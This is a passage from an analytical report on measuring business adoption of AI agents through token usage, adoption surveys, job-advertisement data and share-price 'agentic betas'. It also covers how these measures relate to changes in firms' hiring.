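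Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tried a more direct test for agents. Agents that work around the clock should keep using tokens at weekends. If $u$ is the share of weekday tokens that comes from such agents, and all other use falls at weekends to a fraction $w$ of its weekday level, then the ratio of weekend to weekday tokens is

$$R = u + (1-u)\,w$$

If $w$ is 0.2, a rise in $u$ from 5% to 50% would increase the ratio from 0.24 to 0.60. Stevens found no such rise. Businesses' token use fell sharply at weekends, as their overall card spending did.

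This is good evidence that few of these businesses have agents running unattended all week, but they may still have many agents. For example, a programmer may give an agent half an hour of work on a Tuesday and check the result, and an agent that handles invoices will have little to do on Sunday if no invoices arrive. The weekend ratio is still worth following because growth in total use does not affect it unless the weekly pattern changes.

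### Why adoption rates disagree

Allen compares BTOS with two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individual workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty questions senior executives. The five estimates below date from about the same time.

| Source | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
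| BTOS, weighted by employment | Share of employment in firms using AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Ramp | Share of businesses in Ramp's sample paying for AI | 46.6% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of employment in firms using AI | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from whether large firms count for more than small ones. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the employees. Combining Allen's breakdown by size with the October 2026 rates in Willison's chart gives about 23% of firms using AI. Weighting the same rates by employment gives about 34%.

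The executives' 78% also reflects a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. The figure for large language models alone was 54%. Executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, 10% to 11% of whom said they did not know whether the business used AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use it.

Which rate to use depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know how many small firms have started using AI needs the first row of the table, while one estimating how many workers might be affected should start with an employment-weighted figure. Both need to use the same source over time, because switching from BTOS to the executives' survey would quadruple measured adoption even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

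### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are consistent with one another, since producing 0.8% more with 1.4% higher productivity takes about 0.6% fewer people.

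Across the four countries, the predicted reduction is about 1.75 million jobs by 2028. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their view probably deserves more weight, but nobody can check it for some time. BTOS expectations of AI use six months ahead were fairly accurate, but the effect of AI on jobs three years ahead is much harder to predict. Even a wrong forecast can affect employment if managers act on it, as Klarna's managers may have done when the company stopped hiring.

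BTOS has twice included a question about the effect of AI on employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, although many more firms were using AI.

Other answers changed more. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share that said it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share that said "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%. If AI replaces tasks before it replaces jobs, this question could give early warning of a fall in employment. The evidence is thin because it comes from two surveys, one before the change in wording and one after, and these firms were only about a tenth of AI users.

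### Asking about agents

Like most business surveys, BTOS has no core question about agents. It mentions virtual agents for customer service only as one example of AI. The winter 2025–26 supplement is slightly more relevant because it covers how firms changed in order to use AI. Among firms using AI, 15% had built new workflows and 64% had changed nothing about the business. Firms with new workflows seem more likely to use agents, though many may have only written a procedure for using a chatbot.

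The British government's survey is more useful because its first wave, in early 2025, covered agentic AI and found it in about 1% of firms. The second wave, reported in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), revisits the same topics and is based on 3,503 telephone interviews, about as many as the first. Two random samples of that size could detect a rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

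The survey is slow to produce results. Its interviews ran from 7 January to 21 April 2026, and the report came out in October. Codex was spreading so quickly in those months that the April data could be badly out of date by publication. A yearly survey like this is better suited to measuring how far agents have spread, so that analysts can check whether faster data series predicted it.

Statisticians could add a question about agents to a faster survey, but they would have to word it carefully. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the Census Bureau began asking shops about self-checkout lanes in 2017, some supermarkets removed theirs and Amazon opened shops that needed no checkout. A question that names today's agent products could become outdated just as quickly. Asking whether software had completed a task in several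 steps, and acted in other systems, without a person approving each step would probably stay relevant for longer.

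## Job advertisements that ask for AI skills

Employers who want staff to build or run AI agents often say so in job advertisements. Analysts can search these advertisements for a new term such as "agentic AI" without waiting for a statistical office to add a question to its surveys. However, an advertisement shows only an intention to hire, and it may mention AI for reasons unrelated to the job.

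### From web pages to a data series

Much of the research on vacancies uses data from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that the company collects advertisements from more than 220,000 current and past sources worldwide. It writes a program for each site that regularly copies the advertisements there. Where the program visits daily, a new advertisement reaches the data in about 36 hours. A few arrive up to 14 days late, so data for the most recent fortnight are always slightly incomplete.

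The same vacancy often appears on the employer's own site and on several job boards. Lightcast's programs skip advertisements they have already copied from a site, and the company then compares job titles, employers and locations across sites over 60 days. Lightcast says these checks remove up to 80% of the advertisements it collects. If a small change in the matching rule lowered that share from 80% to 78%, the number of advertisements left would rise by a tenth, even with no new vacancies.

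Matching advertisements to employers is hard because one company may appear under many names. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) grouped names that led to the same top results in a web search. Only 66% of the advertisements in its data gave an employer's name, and only 41% had an industry code. Recruitment agencies also complicate matching because they advertise jobs at other firms. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), a study of junior employment, left out the 1% of firms with the most advertisements per hire, many of which were agencies.

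Software searches the text of each advertisement for skills on a list. *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (Magrini, 2025) reports that Lightcast's list has over 350 AI skills and that a single match is enough to classify an advertisement as an "AI job". An advertisement for an engineer who will build agents all day therefore counts the same as one for a recruiter who should have some familiarity with machine learning.

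### Missing jobs and ghost vacancies

Lightcast reports that its monthly total of job postings has averaged 99.1% of the official US count of job openings since 2013. But errors can cancel out in a total, and the company says that construction, food preparation and the arts may be under-represented because employers there often don't advertise online. *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's data with official figures in four English-speaking countries and found that they matched considerably better by region than by occupation or industry.

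The official survey also counts the jobs open on the last business day of each month, so a job that stays open for three months appears three times, while advertisement data usually count it once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) multiplied the official figures by 0.65 to make them comparable with advertisement data from Burning Glass, a company that later became part of Lightcast. The two series then moved together for most of 2010–2018, but advertisements dipped between 2015 and 2017 when official openings did not.

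Builders and cooks rarely need AI skills, so leaving out their jobs makes the AI share of advertisements too high. The share tends to fall as employers advertise more of these jobs online. Kalyani and colleagues found that the average skill level of the jobs in their data fell by about 0.7% a year.

The data include "ghost" vacancies, which no one is trying to fill, because advertisements are collected automatically from web pages that don't show whether the employer means to hire. A firm may leave an advertisement up after filling the job, or keep one up permanently to collect CVs. Lightcast describes its data as a measure of "recruitment marketing", which is only imperfectly related to vacancies. Ghosts distort the AI share only if they are more or less common among AI jobs than among others. They could well be more common, since a firm that wants to impress investors has a reason to advertise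 for AI staff before it has the money to hire them. Comparing each firm's advertisements with its later hires would help to show whether they are.

### Who is advertising for agent skills

Hatton and Lowney, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, counted more than 86,000 US advertisements in 2025 that named agentic AI skills. The number rose by more than 280% in a year, which implies roughly 23,000 in 2024. In Australia, mentions of agentic AI on the job site SEEK almost tripled in the year to September 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*.

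Most of the US advertisements were for people who build agents. Six of the ten occupations whose advertisements mentioned agentic skills most often were technical. The median salary was $153,000, compared with $125,000 for all IT jobs. Fortune 1000 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, placed about 30% of these advertisements but only 12% of all advertisements. The leading employers included Amazon, Microsoft, KPMG and Accenture, which build agents to sell as well as to use.

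These figures reflect the supply of agents more than their use. If an insurer pays Accenture to install agents, the advertisement for an engineer is listed under Accenture and counted in the consulting industry, and the insurer may never advertise. Such advertisements could still come before wider use, since someone has to build the agents first. But an analyst who compared each firm's advertisements with its own later use of agents would miss the connection.

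Hatton and Lowney note that hiring for generative AI also began with engineers before it spread to fields such as marketing. A similar spread in advertisements for agentic skills would be a more useful signal than the total number of such advertisements. For example, advertisements for claims handlers who can supervise agents would suggest that insurers had started using agents.

### What counts as an AI job

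The large job site Indeed tracks the share of its US advertisements that mention AI, which reached a record 4.2% in December 2025, according to its research group, Indeed Hiring Lab. Lightcast's figures suggest a similar level. Hatton and Lowney report that specialised AI occupations made up 0.3% of all advertisements in early 2026 and 7% of advertisements that asked for AI skills, which implies that roughly 4% of all advertisements asked for AI skills.

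At the end of 2025, the number of advertisements mentioning AI was 134% above its February 2020 level but still below its early 2022 peak. Their share of all advertisements was nonetheless a record, because employers were advertising fewer jobs overall. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that advertisements with AI skills on SEEK rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all advertisements fell by 6.4%. The AI share therefore rose by about 84%. The share could rise even without any growth in AI jobs, because Borri and colleagues found that firms exposed to agents cut their advertisements overall but did not significantly cut those that expected workers to use AI tools.

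Many mentions of AI in job advertisements do not describe a skill. Indeed Hiring Lab studied several hundred thousand advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained at least one of 591 AI keywords, and grouped them by the words around each mention. About 52% concerned developing AI or using it directly. Another 13.6% concerned tools for recruiting staff, such as a text-messaging service for applicants, and about a quarter had no clear context, as when a firm called itself "AI-first". In food preparation and service, 95% of mentions were about recruiting tools. The method wrongly counted some mentions of AI in patient care as recruiting, so 13.6% is probably a little too high.

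Whether to count a mention of an AI recruiting tool depends on what is being measured. If a restaurant states in a job advertisement that it screens applicants with AI, that is evidence that the restaurant uses AI, but not that its cooks need AI skills. The 52% figure also combines people who build AI with people who write prompts for it, so it doesn't separate the supply of AI from its use.

Ignoring the first and last 50 words of a job advertisement, where firms usually put standard descriptions of themselves, removes much of the irrelevant text. Kalyani and colleagues read 1,000 advertisements that mentioned new technologies and found that 80% of mentions described a task in the job, while 16% described only the company. When they ignored those words, 91% of mentions described a task and 4% described only the company.

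Data from different countries can also give different impressions of which jobs require AI skills. AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) reports on a Singapore government study of over 300,000 advertisements a year. In contrast, SEEK's chief economist says most mentions of AI in Australia are in information and communication technology. Differences between the two economies, or in what counts as an AI mention, may explain some of the gap.

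### When the mix of jobs changes

Indeed's tracker fell after early 2022 and did not start rising again until mid-2023, because employers had cut back on hiring for data science and similar jobs, where mentions of AI were most common. This is a composition shift, like the one that pooling older and newer GitHub projects would cause. ChatGPT came out during that period, so an analyst who used the tracker to measure the spread of AI would have concluded that AI use was falling when millions of people were starting to use it.

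Suppose 30% of software advertisements and 2% of all others mention AI. If software makes up 10% of advertisements, the overall AI share is 4.8%. If software then falls to 5% of advertisements, the overall share drops to 3.4%, although employers in both groups are just as likely to mention AI as before.

The next case is more realistic because mentions of AI increase at the same time.

| | Start | Only the mix changes | The mix and mentions change |
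|---|---|---|---|
| Software's share of advertisements | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Software advertisements that mention AI | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Other advertisements that mention AI | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All advertisements that mention AI | 4.8% | 3.4% | 4.85% |

In the last column, AI has become more common in both groups, but the total has barely moved. To separate the two influences, let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of all advertisements and $m_g$ the share of its advertisements that mention AI. The overall share is $S = \sum_g w_g m_g$, and its change between two dates is exactly

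$$\Delta S = \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta m_g}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{m}_g\,\Delta w_g}_{\text{between groups}}$$

where a bar means the average of the two dates. From the first column to the last, the within-group term is $0.075 \times 10 + 0.925 \times 1 = 1.675$ percentage points. The between-group term is $35 \times (-0.05) + 2.5 \times 0.05 = -1.625$ points. The sum is the 0.05-point rise in the total.

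A forecaster who needs a regular series can hold the occupations' weights fixed. The AI share rises by 1.9 percentage points (from 4.8% to 6.7%) if software's weight is fixed at 10%, and by 1.45 points (from 3.4% to 4.85%) if it is fixed at 5%. The size of the rise depends on the weights, but both versions show growth that does not appear in the ordinary share. Analysts who want to predict how many workers will use AI could weight each occupation by its employment, which changes more slowly than its advertisements.

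Indeed's tracker would probably show steeper growth if it held each sector's share of advertisements fixed. At the end of 2025, technology advertisements were 34% below their February 2020 level, while all advertisements were 6% above it. Technology's share of the total had therefore fallen by more than a third, which lowered the tracker. Within technology, the number of advertisements that mentioned AI was up by about 45%, so their share of technology advertisements had more than doubled.

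The calculation removes only changes between the groups an analyst has defined. If machine-learning engineers replace web developers within software, the change will appear as growth within that group. Finer groups help, but each contains fewer advertisements, so chance has more influence. Base weights also become outdated, and an occupation that did not exist in the base year has no weight. Statisticians can deal with this by updating the weights each year and linking the yearly changes.

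To study how technologies spread among firms, Kalyani and colleagues kept only the 10,496 firms that advertised in every year. This prevents new employers entering the data from changing the result, but the remaining firms placed 865 advertisements a year on average, so the sample provides little evidence about small businesses.

AI may also change the mix of advertisements. If agents allow software firms to hire fewer programmers, software's share of advertisements will fall, and a fixed-weight series will not show that fall. Analysts therefore need to look at the between-group term as well.

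### Changes to the list of skills

Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Lightcast says it also revises the tags for occupations, employers and skills every four weeks, so figures for past months can change.

A fixed list of skills would also mislead, since the AI share it measures might fall only because the vocabulary had changed. Acemoglu and colleagues used 33 skills, including "virtual agents" and Word2vec, a language tool from 2013. Today their list would count an advertisement for someone to run a call centre's "virtual agents", but could miss one for an engineer to build agents with LangChain, a popular programming framework.

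Lightcast added its category of agentic skills for the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index. The 280% growth figure therefore comes from applying a recent list of skills to older advertisements. Lightcast could make future changes easier to interpret by publishing each year's figures under both the old and the new list, much like an overlap sample in BTOS.

Product names are especially unreliable indicators. Hatton and Lowney found that advertisements mentioning "ChatGPT" and "Chatbot" fell in 2025, while mentions of Claude in SEEK's advertisements rose by 274% in one quarter of 2026. Demand for AI would therefore appear to be falling or rising sharply, depending on which of these terms a series tracked.

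### Do AI advertisements come before adoption?

Acemoglu and colleagues argued that firms leave "footprints" of AI adoption when they hire people to work on it. In their model, the AI services a workplace produces, $a$, depend on its AI software and machinery, $k$, and its in-house AI staff, $\ell$:

$$a = \min(k, \ell)$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so a workplace that doubles its use of AI must double its AI staff. This simplification was reasonable when firms trained their own models, but it fits agents badly because an accounting firm can subscribe to an agent without hiring anyone. The study includes the caveat that advertisements will understate AI use where firms buy the work of outside AI specialists.

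"Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies" scores each workplace's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could affect its work, from the jobs it advertised in 2010–2012. It leaves out the information and professional services sectors, where AI is mostly developed for sale to others. By 2016–2018, advertisements asking for AI skills had grown by about 16% more for each standard deviation of exposure, roughly the difference between finance and mining. The figure fell to 9% when comparing workplaces in the same industry. With a different exposure score, based on patents, the link almost disappeared after accounting for the share of sales and administrative jobs.

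Exposure therefore predicted AI advertisements several years ahead, at least by one exposure score. But the study used those advertisements as its measure of adoption, so it could not test whether they come before adoption. The rise in AI advertisements also did not clearly come before the study's other main result, a fall in hiring for non-AI jobs at exposed workplaces, because both changes happened mainly between 2014 and 2018. The study found no effect on total employment in exposed industries or occupations.

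Kalyani and colleagues covered many more technologies. They searched US patents for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1970, used Wikipedia to pick out the technologies, and looked for the phrases in job advertisements and in earnings calls, where companies discuss results with investors. The 1,286 technologies included machine learning and smartphones. Technologies that executives mentioned often also appeared often in advertisements, and one count explained 57% of the variation in the other. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found a similar match for generative AI across industries. Both findings concern which technologies or industries had the most mentions, so they don't show where mentions increased first.

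When patenting of a technology first took off, about 57% of the related jobs were in occupations that typically require a degree, and this share fell by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Jobs that involved using a technology spread across the country about two and a half times as fast as jobs developing or producing it. Agentic skills are now concentrated among well-paid engineers, which fits this pattern, and a shift towards jobs that involve using agents would be a sign of wider diffusion. The shift is difficult to detect, though. Human checks found that the study's keyword method had correctly classified only 63% of development and production jobs and 68% of jobs that involved use.

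Patents would give much less warning than the study's dates suggest. The study dates a technology's take-off to the first year that has enough patents, weighted by later citations, and is followed by five years of growth of at least 10% a year. Each annual figure is an average that includes the next two years. An analyst would therefore need about seven more years of patents to confirm the date, and could not confirm a 2024 take-off until 2031.

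### Advertisements and junior employment

Hosseini and Lichtinger provide the best evidence that such advertisements are a leading indicator, although of junior employment rather than adoption. They looked for "integrators", people hired to bring generative AI into a firm's work. Of 198.8 million advertisements, 603,152 contained a relevant keyword. A language model classified 131,845 of these as integrator jobs, so a keyword count alone would have given more than four times as many.

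Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for an AI integrator. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but 16% of its employment. About 52% of the adopters were in information and professional services, the sectors that Acemoglu and colleagues excluded. Some of these firms helped other firms to integrate AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger assumed that they also used it themselves.

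The researchers checked the measure against workers' descriptions of their jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose by about 1.4 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, from a base of 3.1%. This supports the classification of firms as adopters, but it does not show that each firm began using AI around the date of its advertisement.

The study then compared adopters with other firms before and after that date. Junior employment did not differ significantly between the two groups in the eight quarters before the advertisement. It began to fall at adopters about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters, mainly because they hired fewer people. Senior employment did not fall comparably. Advertisements appear in the data within days, so a two-quarter lead would give almost six months of warning.

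A second comparison, between all firms that ever advertised for an integrator and other firms, makes the timing less certain. Junior employment at the advertising firms began to fall relative to the others in the first quarter of 2023, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Fewer than a fifth of these firms can have advertised by March 2023, since only about 30 a month did so before 2023 and the monthly number peaked at 456 that August. By mid-2024, most had either advertised less than a year earlier or not yet advertised. If junior employment usually began to fall two quarters after an advertisement, the average fall by mid-2024 should have been much smaller than 9%.

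Many firms may have slowed junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, as Klarna did, and advertised for an integrator later. Hosseini and Lichtinger consider this plausible but could not test it directly. Something else may have affected these firms in 2023, although controlling for industry did not change the result and the study found no sign that higher interest rates explained it. The advertisements therefore seem more useful for identifying which firms will cut junior jobs than for predicting when. The data end in early 2025, before agents became common, so the interval could be different now.

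### Adopters that never advertise

Most firms that use AI do not mention it in their job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 5.7% of firms advertising on Indeed in November 2025 mentioned AI in at least one advertisement, while about 17% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) used AI. If both sources covered the same firms, at least about two-thirds of AI users would have had no such advertisement. Advertisements could have preceded adoption at those firms only if the firms had posted them earlier and then stopped.

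Indeed's measure also depends on how much a firm recruits. If each advertisement has a probability $q$ of mentioning AI, independently of the others, a firm with $n$ advertisements has at least one mention with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 4%, this is 4% for a firm with one advertisement, 34% for a firm with ten and 98% for a firm with a hundred. Some of the gap Indeed found between large and small recruiters therefore comes simply from the number of advertisements they post. Half of the top 1% of firms by number of advertisements counted as adopters, compared with 1.3% of the bottom third. A hiring freeze would also make a firm less likely to count as an adopter, so a measure like this could have missed Klarna, one of the best-known adopters.

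Advertisements may also stop mentioning a skill once everyone has it. Kalyani and colleagues call this "obliteration by incorporation", a phrase from the sociologist Robert Merton. Hatton and Lowney give the example of email, once a valuable skill and now one that employers take for granted. The share of advertisements that mention agents could therefore fall while their use grows. If 20% of advertised jobs use agents and 30% of the advertisements for those jobs say so, 6% of all advertisements mention agents. If use later reaches 80% of jobs but only 5% of the advertisements for jobs that use agents mention them, the share falls to 4%.

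A fall in mentions of agent skills in job advertisements could mean that employers have lost interest in agents, or that agents have become so ordinary that employers no longer list the skills. Usage records and surveys can help tell these apart, since they should show use still rising in the second case. Advertisements are likely to be most informative early on, when the skills are still rare enough for employers to ask for them by name.

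## Whether firms exposed to agents advertise fewer jobs

Job advertisements can give warning of AI's effects even if they never mention AI, because a firm that stops recruiting, as Klarna did, advertises fewer jobs before its staff numbers fall. Two 2026 studies used Lightcast's data to check whether firms more exposed to AI later advertised fewer jobs. One found no decline, and the other found a clear one.

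### No decline up to November 2025

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, tested whether AI adoption in one month predicted the number of new advertisements one, three, six or twelve months later. The two Federal Reserve economists estimated

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{adoption}_{i,t-k} + \gamma X_i + \text{month}_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

$y_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of the number of new job advertisements firm $i$ posts in month $t$, and $k$ is the lag in months. The other terms control for lasting differences between industries and states, or between firms, and for changes in the whole labour market, such as the slowdown in recruiting after the pandemic recovery.

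They measured adoption in two ways. The first was the share of firms in each of 72 industries that reported in BTOS that they used AI or expected to within six months. The second, calculated for each of 1.05 million firms, was the share of the firm's earlier job advertisements that asked for AI or machine-learning skills.

| Measure of adoption | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
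| Firms in the industry using AI | 0.341 | 0.286 | −0.032 | 0.494 |
| Firms in the industry expecting to use AI | 0.551 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| AI share of a firm's own advertisements | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| The same, for firms with 300 or more advertisements | 0.210 | 0.157 | 0.072 | 0.015 |

The first coefficient, 0.341, means that an industry where adoption rose by 10 percentage points more than in others had about 3.4% more advertisements a month later. Only one of the eight industry estimates, a positive one, was significant at the 5% level. Most of the estimates for individual firms were significant, but the effects were tiny. AI skills appeared in only 1.6% of advertisements, so even if the link were entirely causal, AI adoption would have raised advertising in 2025 by only 0.04% to 0.13%.

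The industry estimates are much less precise. At six months, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a 10-point rise in adoption runs from a 4.0% fall in job advertisements to a 3.4% rise, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

The estimates for individual firms are precise, but they depend on which firms want AI specialists. A firm expanding its technology department will probably advertise more jobs of every kind, and more of those advertisements will mention AI. The coefficient shrinks to zero over a year, which would fit a short burst of hiring. Liu and Webber do not treat the link as causal either. They also caution that they studied total advertisements, which could hide a fall in some occupations if firms advertised other jobs instead.

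The data stop in November 2025 because the Census Bureau then changed its question about AI. The analysis uses a six-month lag, so its latest comparison pairs job advertisements in November with AI adoption in May 2025, long before the surge in agentic tokens that winter.

### Measuring exposure through share prices

Borri and colleagues used the stock market to measure exposure to agents specifically. If investors think a company stands to gain from agents, its shares should do better than usual in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. For each company, the researchers estimated

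$$r_{i,\tau} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_\tau + \beta_i^{m}\, r_{m,\tau} + \varepsilon_{i,\tau}$$

where $r_{i,\tau}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in week $\tau$, beyond what a safe investment would have earned, and $r_{m,\tau}$ is the same for the whole market. $F_\tau$ is that week's growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, and $\beta_i$ is the company's "agentic beta". If the beta is 0.02, for example, a week in which token growth is 36 points higher than usual (one standard deviation) adds about 0.7 percentage points to the return.

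The researchers recalculated each company's beta every month, using the latest 26 weeks of returns. They then rescaled the betas to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

The companies counted as most exposed are those whose shares rise when the use of agents grows, so a high beta does not mean that agents threaten a company. A company whose shares fall when agents spread, perhaps because agents could replace its product, has a negative beta and counts as less exposed than one that agents don't affect at all. Makers of consumer durables had the highest average beta of any industry, and health companies had the most negative. Investors might expect high-beta companies to save on labour, but they might also expect them to sell more, which would normally mean more hiring. It was therefore hard to predict whether companies with higher betas would advertise more jobs or fewer.

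The researchers matched the betas to 1,784 listed companies, which placed 34.8 million US job advertisements between January 2022 and July 2026, about 18% of Lightcast's total. For each company, they compared average monthly advertisements over the next three, six or nine months with the average for the latest three months. They also calculated a "broad AI beta" from OpenRouter's total tokens, spending and active users. The figures below show the percentage difference in this growth for each additional standard deviation of beta, after allowing for industry and for company characteristics such as size and sales growth.

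| | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic beta on its own | −0.87 | −2.11 | −3.20 |
| Broad AI beta on its own | −0.05 | −0.41 | −2.14 |
| Agentic beta, allowing for the broad AI beta | −1.28 | −2.47 | −2.96 |
| Broad AI beta, allowing for the agentic beta | +0.71 | +0.78 | −0.46 |

Companies with higher agentic betas later advertised fewer jobs, and the link was significant at six and nine months. The broad AI beta on its own predicted a significant decline only at nine months, and that result disappeared once the regression included the agentic beta. The two betas have a correlation of about 0.6, so many companies score high or low on both, and the comparison relies on the companies whose two scores differ.

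### After the release of Claude Code 2.0

Other factors, such as poor growth prospects, can affect both a company's share price and its recruiting. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta on 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, and then tracked its job advertisements. Each additional standard deviation of beta predicted 4.73% lower growth in advertisements over six months and 4.33% over nine. The estimate for the first month, 2.17%, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

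Separate regressions for each month from January 2024 show no significant difference in advertising between high-beta and low-beta companies in any month before the release. Afterwards the estimate was negative in every month to June 2026, and largest in January 2026, at 7.6%. This is good evidence that the decline at high-beta companies had not already been under way for years, but it can't rule out another cause that began in autumn 2025.

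The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Allowing for the broad AI beta, the six-month estimates were as follows.

| Type of advertisement | This type | The company's other advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Senior job titles | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
| Junior job titles | −5.0% | −3.7% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |

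The differences for senior titles and long experience were significant but the difference for junior titles was not, so the study is better evidence that companies protected senior posts than that they singled out junior ones. Most advertisements have neither a junior nor a senior title. Advertised wages did not fall.

The results by occupation and industry are harder to reconcile with agents taking over work. Agents work through software, yet the estimated decline in advertisements was about the same for production and transport jobs (2.8%) as for sales and office jobs (2.7%). The decline was also no clearer in the occupations that three published scores rate as most exposed to AI. It was largest at health companies and close to zero at technology and telecoms companies, although coding agents spread early in software.

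Borri and colleagues conclude that the effect is widespread. But if agents were replacing particular tasks, warehouse jobs should have fared better than office jobs. Something unrelated to AI may have slowed recruiting throughout these companies. Or the companies may have paid for AI by hiring less everywhere, in which case agents would have reduced recruiting without doing the work those hires would have done.

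### Testing the share-price measure

Investors react to news within minutes, so share prices could in principle give earlier warning than any survey. But a beta measures what investors seem to expect, not whether a company uses agents, and 26 weeks is a short period over which to estimate it. If a company's shares move by 5% in a typical week for reasons unrelated to agents or the wider market, the standard error of their response to a typical change in token growth over 26 weeks is about $5/\sqrt{26}$, or one percentage point. That is about twice the size of the average response among health companies, which was the most negative of any industry at −0.47 points.

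Every company's beta comes from the same 26 weeks, so these errors are not independent. If they were, they would mostly make a real effect look smaller. For the Claude Code test, the 26 weeks began on 31 March 2025, two days before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and share prices swung sharply. They also included a steep fall in agentic token use on OpenRouter in June. The betas may therefore partly rank companies by how their shares performed in a few unusual weeks. Adding more companies would not average this error out, because the same weeks affect every company's beta.

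Some of the study's other checks are reassuring. Betas based only on open-weight models predicted nothing, so not every series of agentic tokens would have produced the result. When the researchers varied the window from 20 to 34 weeks, the six-month estimate for the whole period stayed between 1.5% and 2.3%, though those windows overlap heavily. A stronger test would be to shuffle the weeks of the token series thousands of times, recalculate the betas each time, and count how often the shuffled data produced a decline as large as 4.73%.

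The period for measuring advertisements was also short. Judging by the number of observations, the three-month estimates use about ten starting months, but the nine-month estimates use only four, from July to October 2025. Those nine-month periods mostly overlap with one another and with the months after Claude Code 2.0, so the two tests are far from independent.

Other events also happened in the same months. A US government shutdown began on 1 October, two days after the release, and Anthropic launched a stronger model in November. Comparing companies within an industry only partly removes the effects of such events. A shutdown affects a defence contractor very differently from a maker of sports equipment, though both may count as manufacturers.

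On its own, the agentic beta also explains only about 0.9% of the variation between companies in job advertising growth over six months, a correlation of roughly −0.1. This implies that a typical company's growth differed from the average by around 50 percentage points, while a difference of one standard deviation in beta corresponded to about five points. An analyst could not use the beta to predict a particular company's advertising, but might still use it to estimate how hundreds of high-beta companies would differ from hundreds of low-beta ones.

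### Relative declines and the national total

Borri and colleagues calculate that one standard deviation more exposure would mean 82 fewer advertisements over six months at an average company, out of about 2,000. Multiplying 82 by the 1,784 companies would not give the total number of missing advertisements, because the average company has a beta of zero by construction. The regression therefore predicts fewer advertisements than average at some companies and more at others. If agents reduced advertising at all companies by the same percentage, the regression would not detect it.

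Dividing companies into four equal groups by their beta makes this easier to see. Over the six months after the release, advertisements fell by 6.3% in the most exposed group and rose by 1.4% in the least exposed. Averaged over nine months, the changes were a 1.3% fall and a 7.1% rise. The gap was slightly larger at nine months, even though the most exposed companies were advertising almost as many jobs as before, because it then came mostly from growth at the least exposed companies.

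### Company filings and earnings calls

To check that the betas were related to agents, the researchers searched companies' later reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In an average six-month period, 5.5% of companies mentioned AI agents in the sections that describe their business and results. Companies with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of about a quarter. Their managers were also 1.46 points more likely to mention agents in earnings calls, an increase of about 7% over the average. When the regressions included both betas, the broad AI beta never predicted significantly more mentions.

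Companies with higher betas therefore talked more about agents afterwards, but the talk could also have come first. If managers were already promoting their company's plans for agents, investors may have bought its shares whenever agents were in the news, and the managers may have kept talking. The researchers partly address this by measuring the change in mentions from a year earlier. A higher agentic beta predicted a larger increase in filings that mentioned agents. For earnings calls, the link was no longer significant after controlling for the broad AI beta.

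Mentions are also a rough measure of use. The study counted a company as deploying AI when a word such as "use" or "adopt" appeared within 80 characters of an AI term. It excluded forward-looking statements and sentences about competitors, but apparently not sentences about customers who use AI. Disclosures are probably better for finding companies to investigate than for measuring the spread of agents, especially when managers have a reason to sound up to date.

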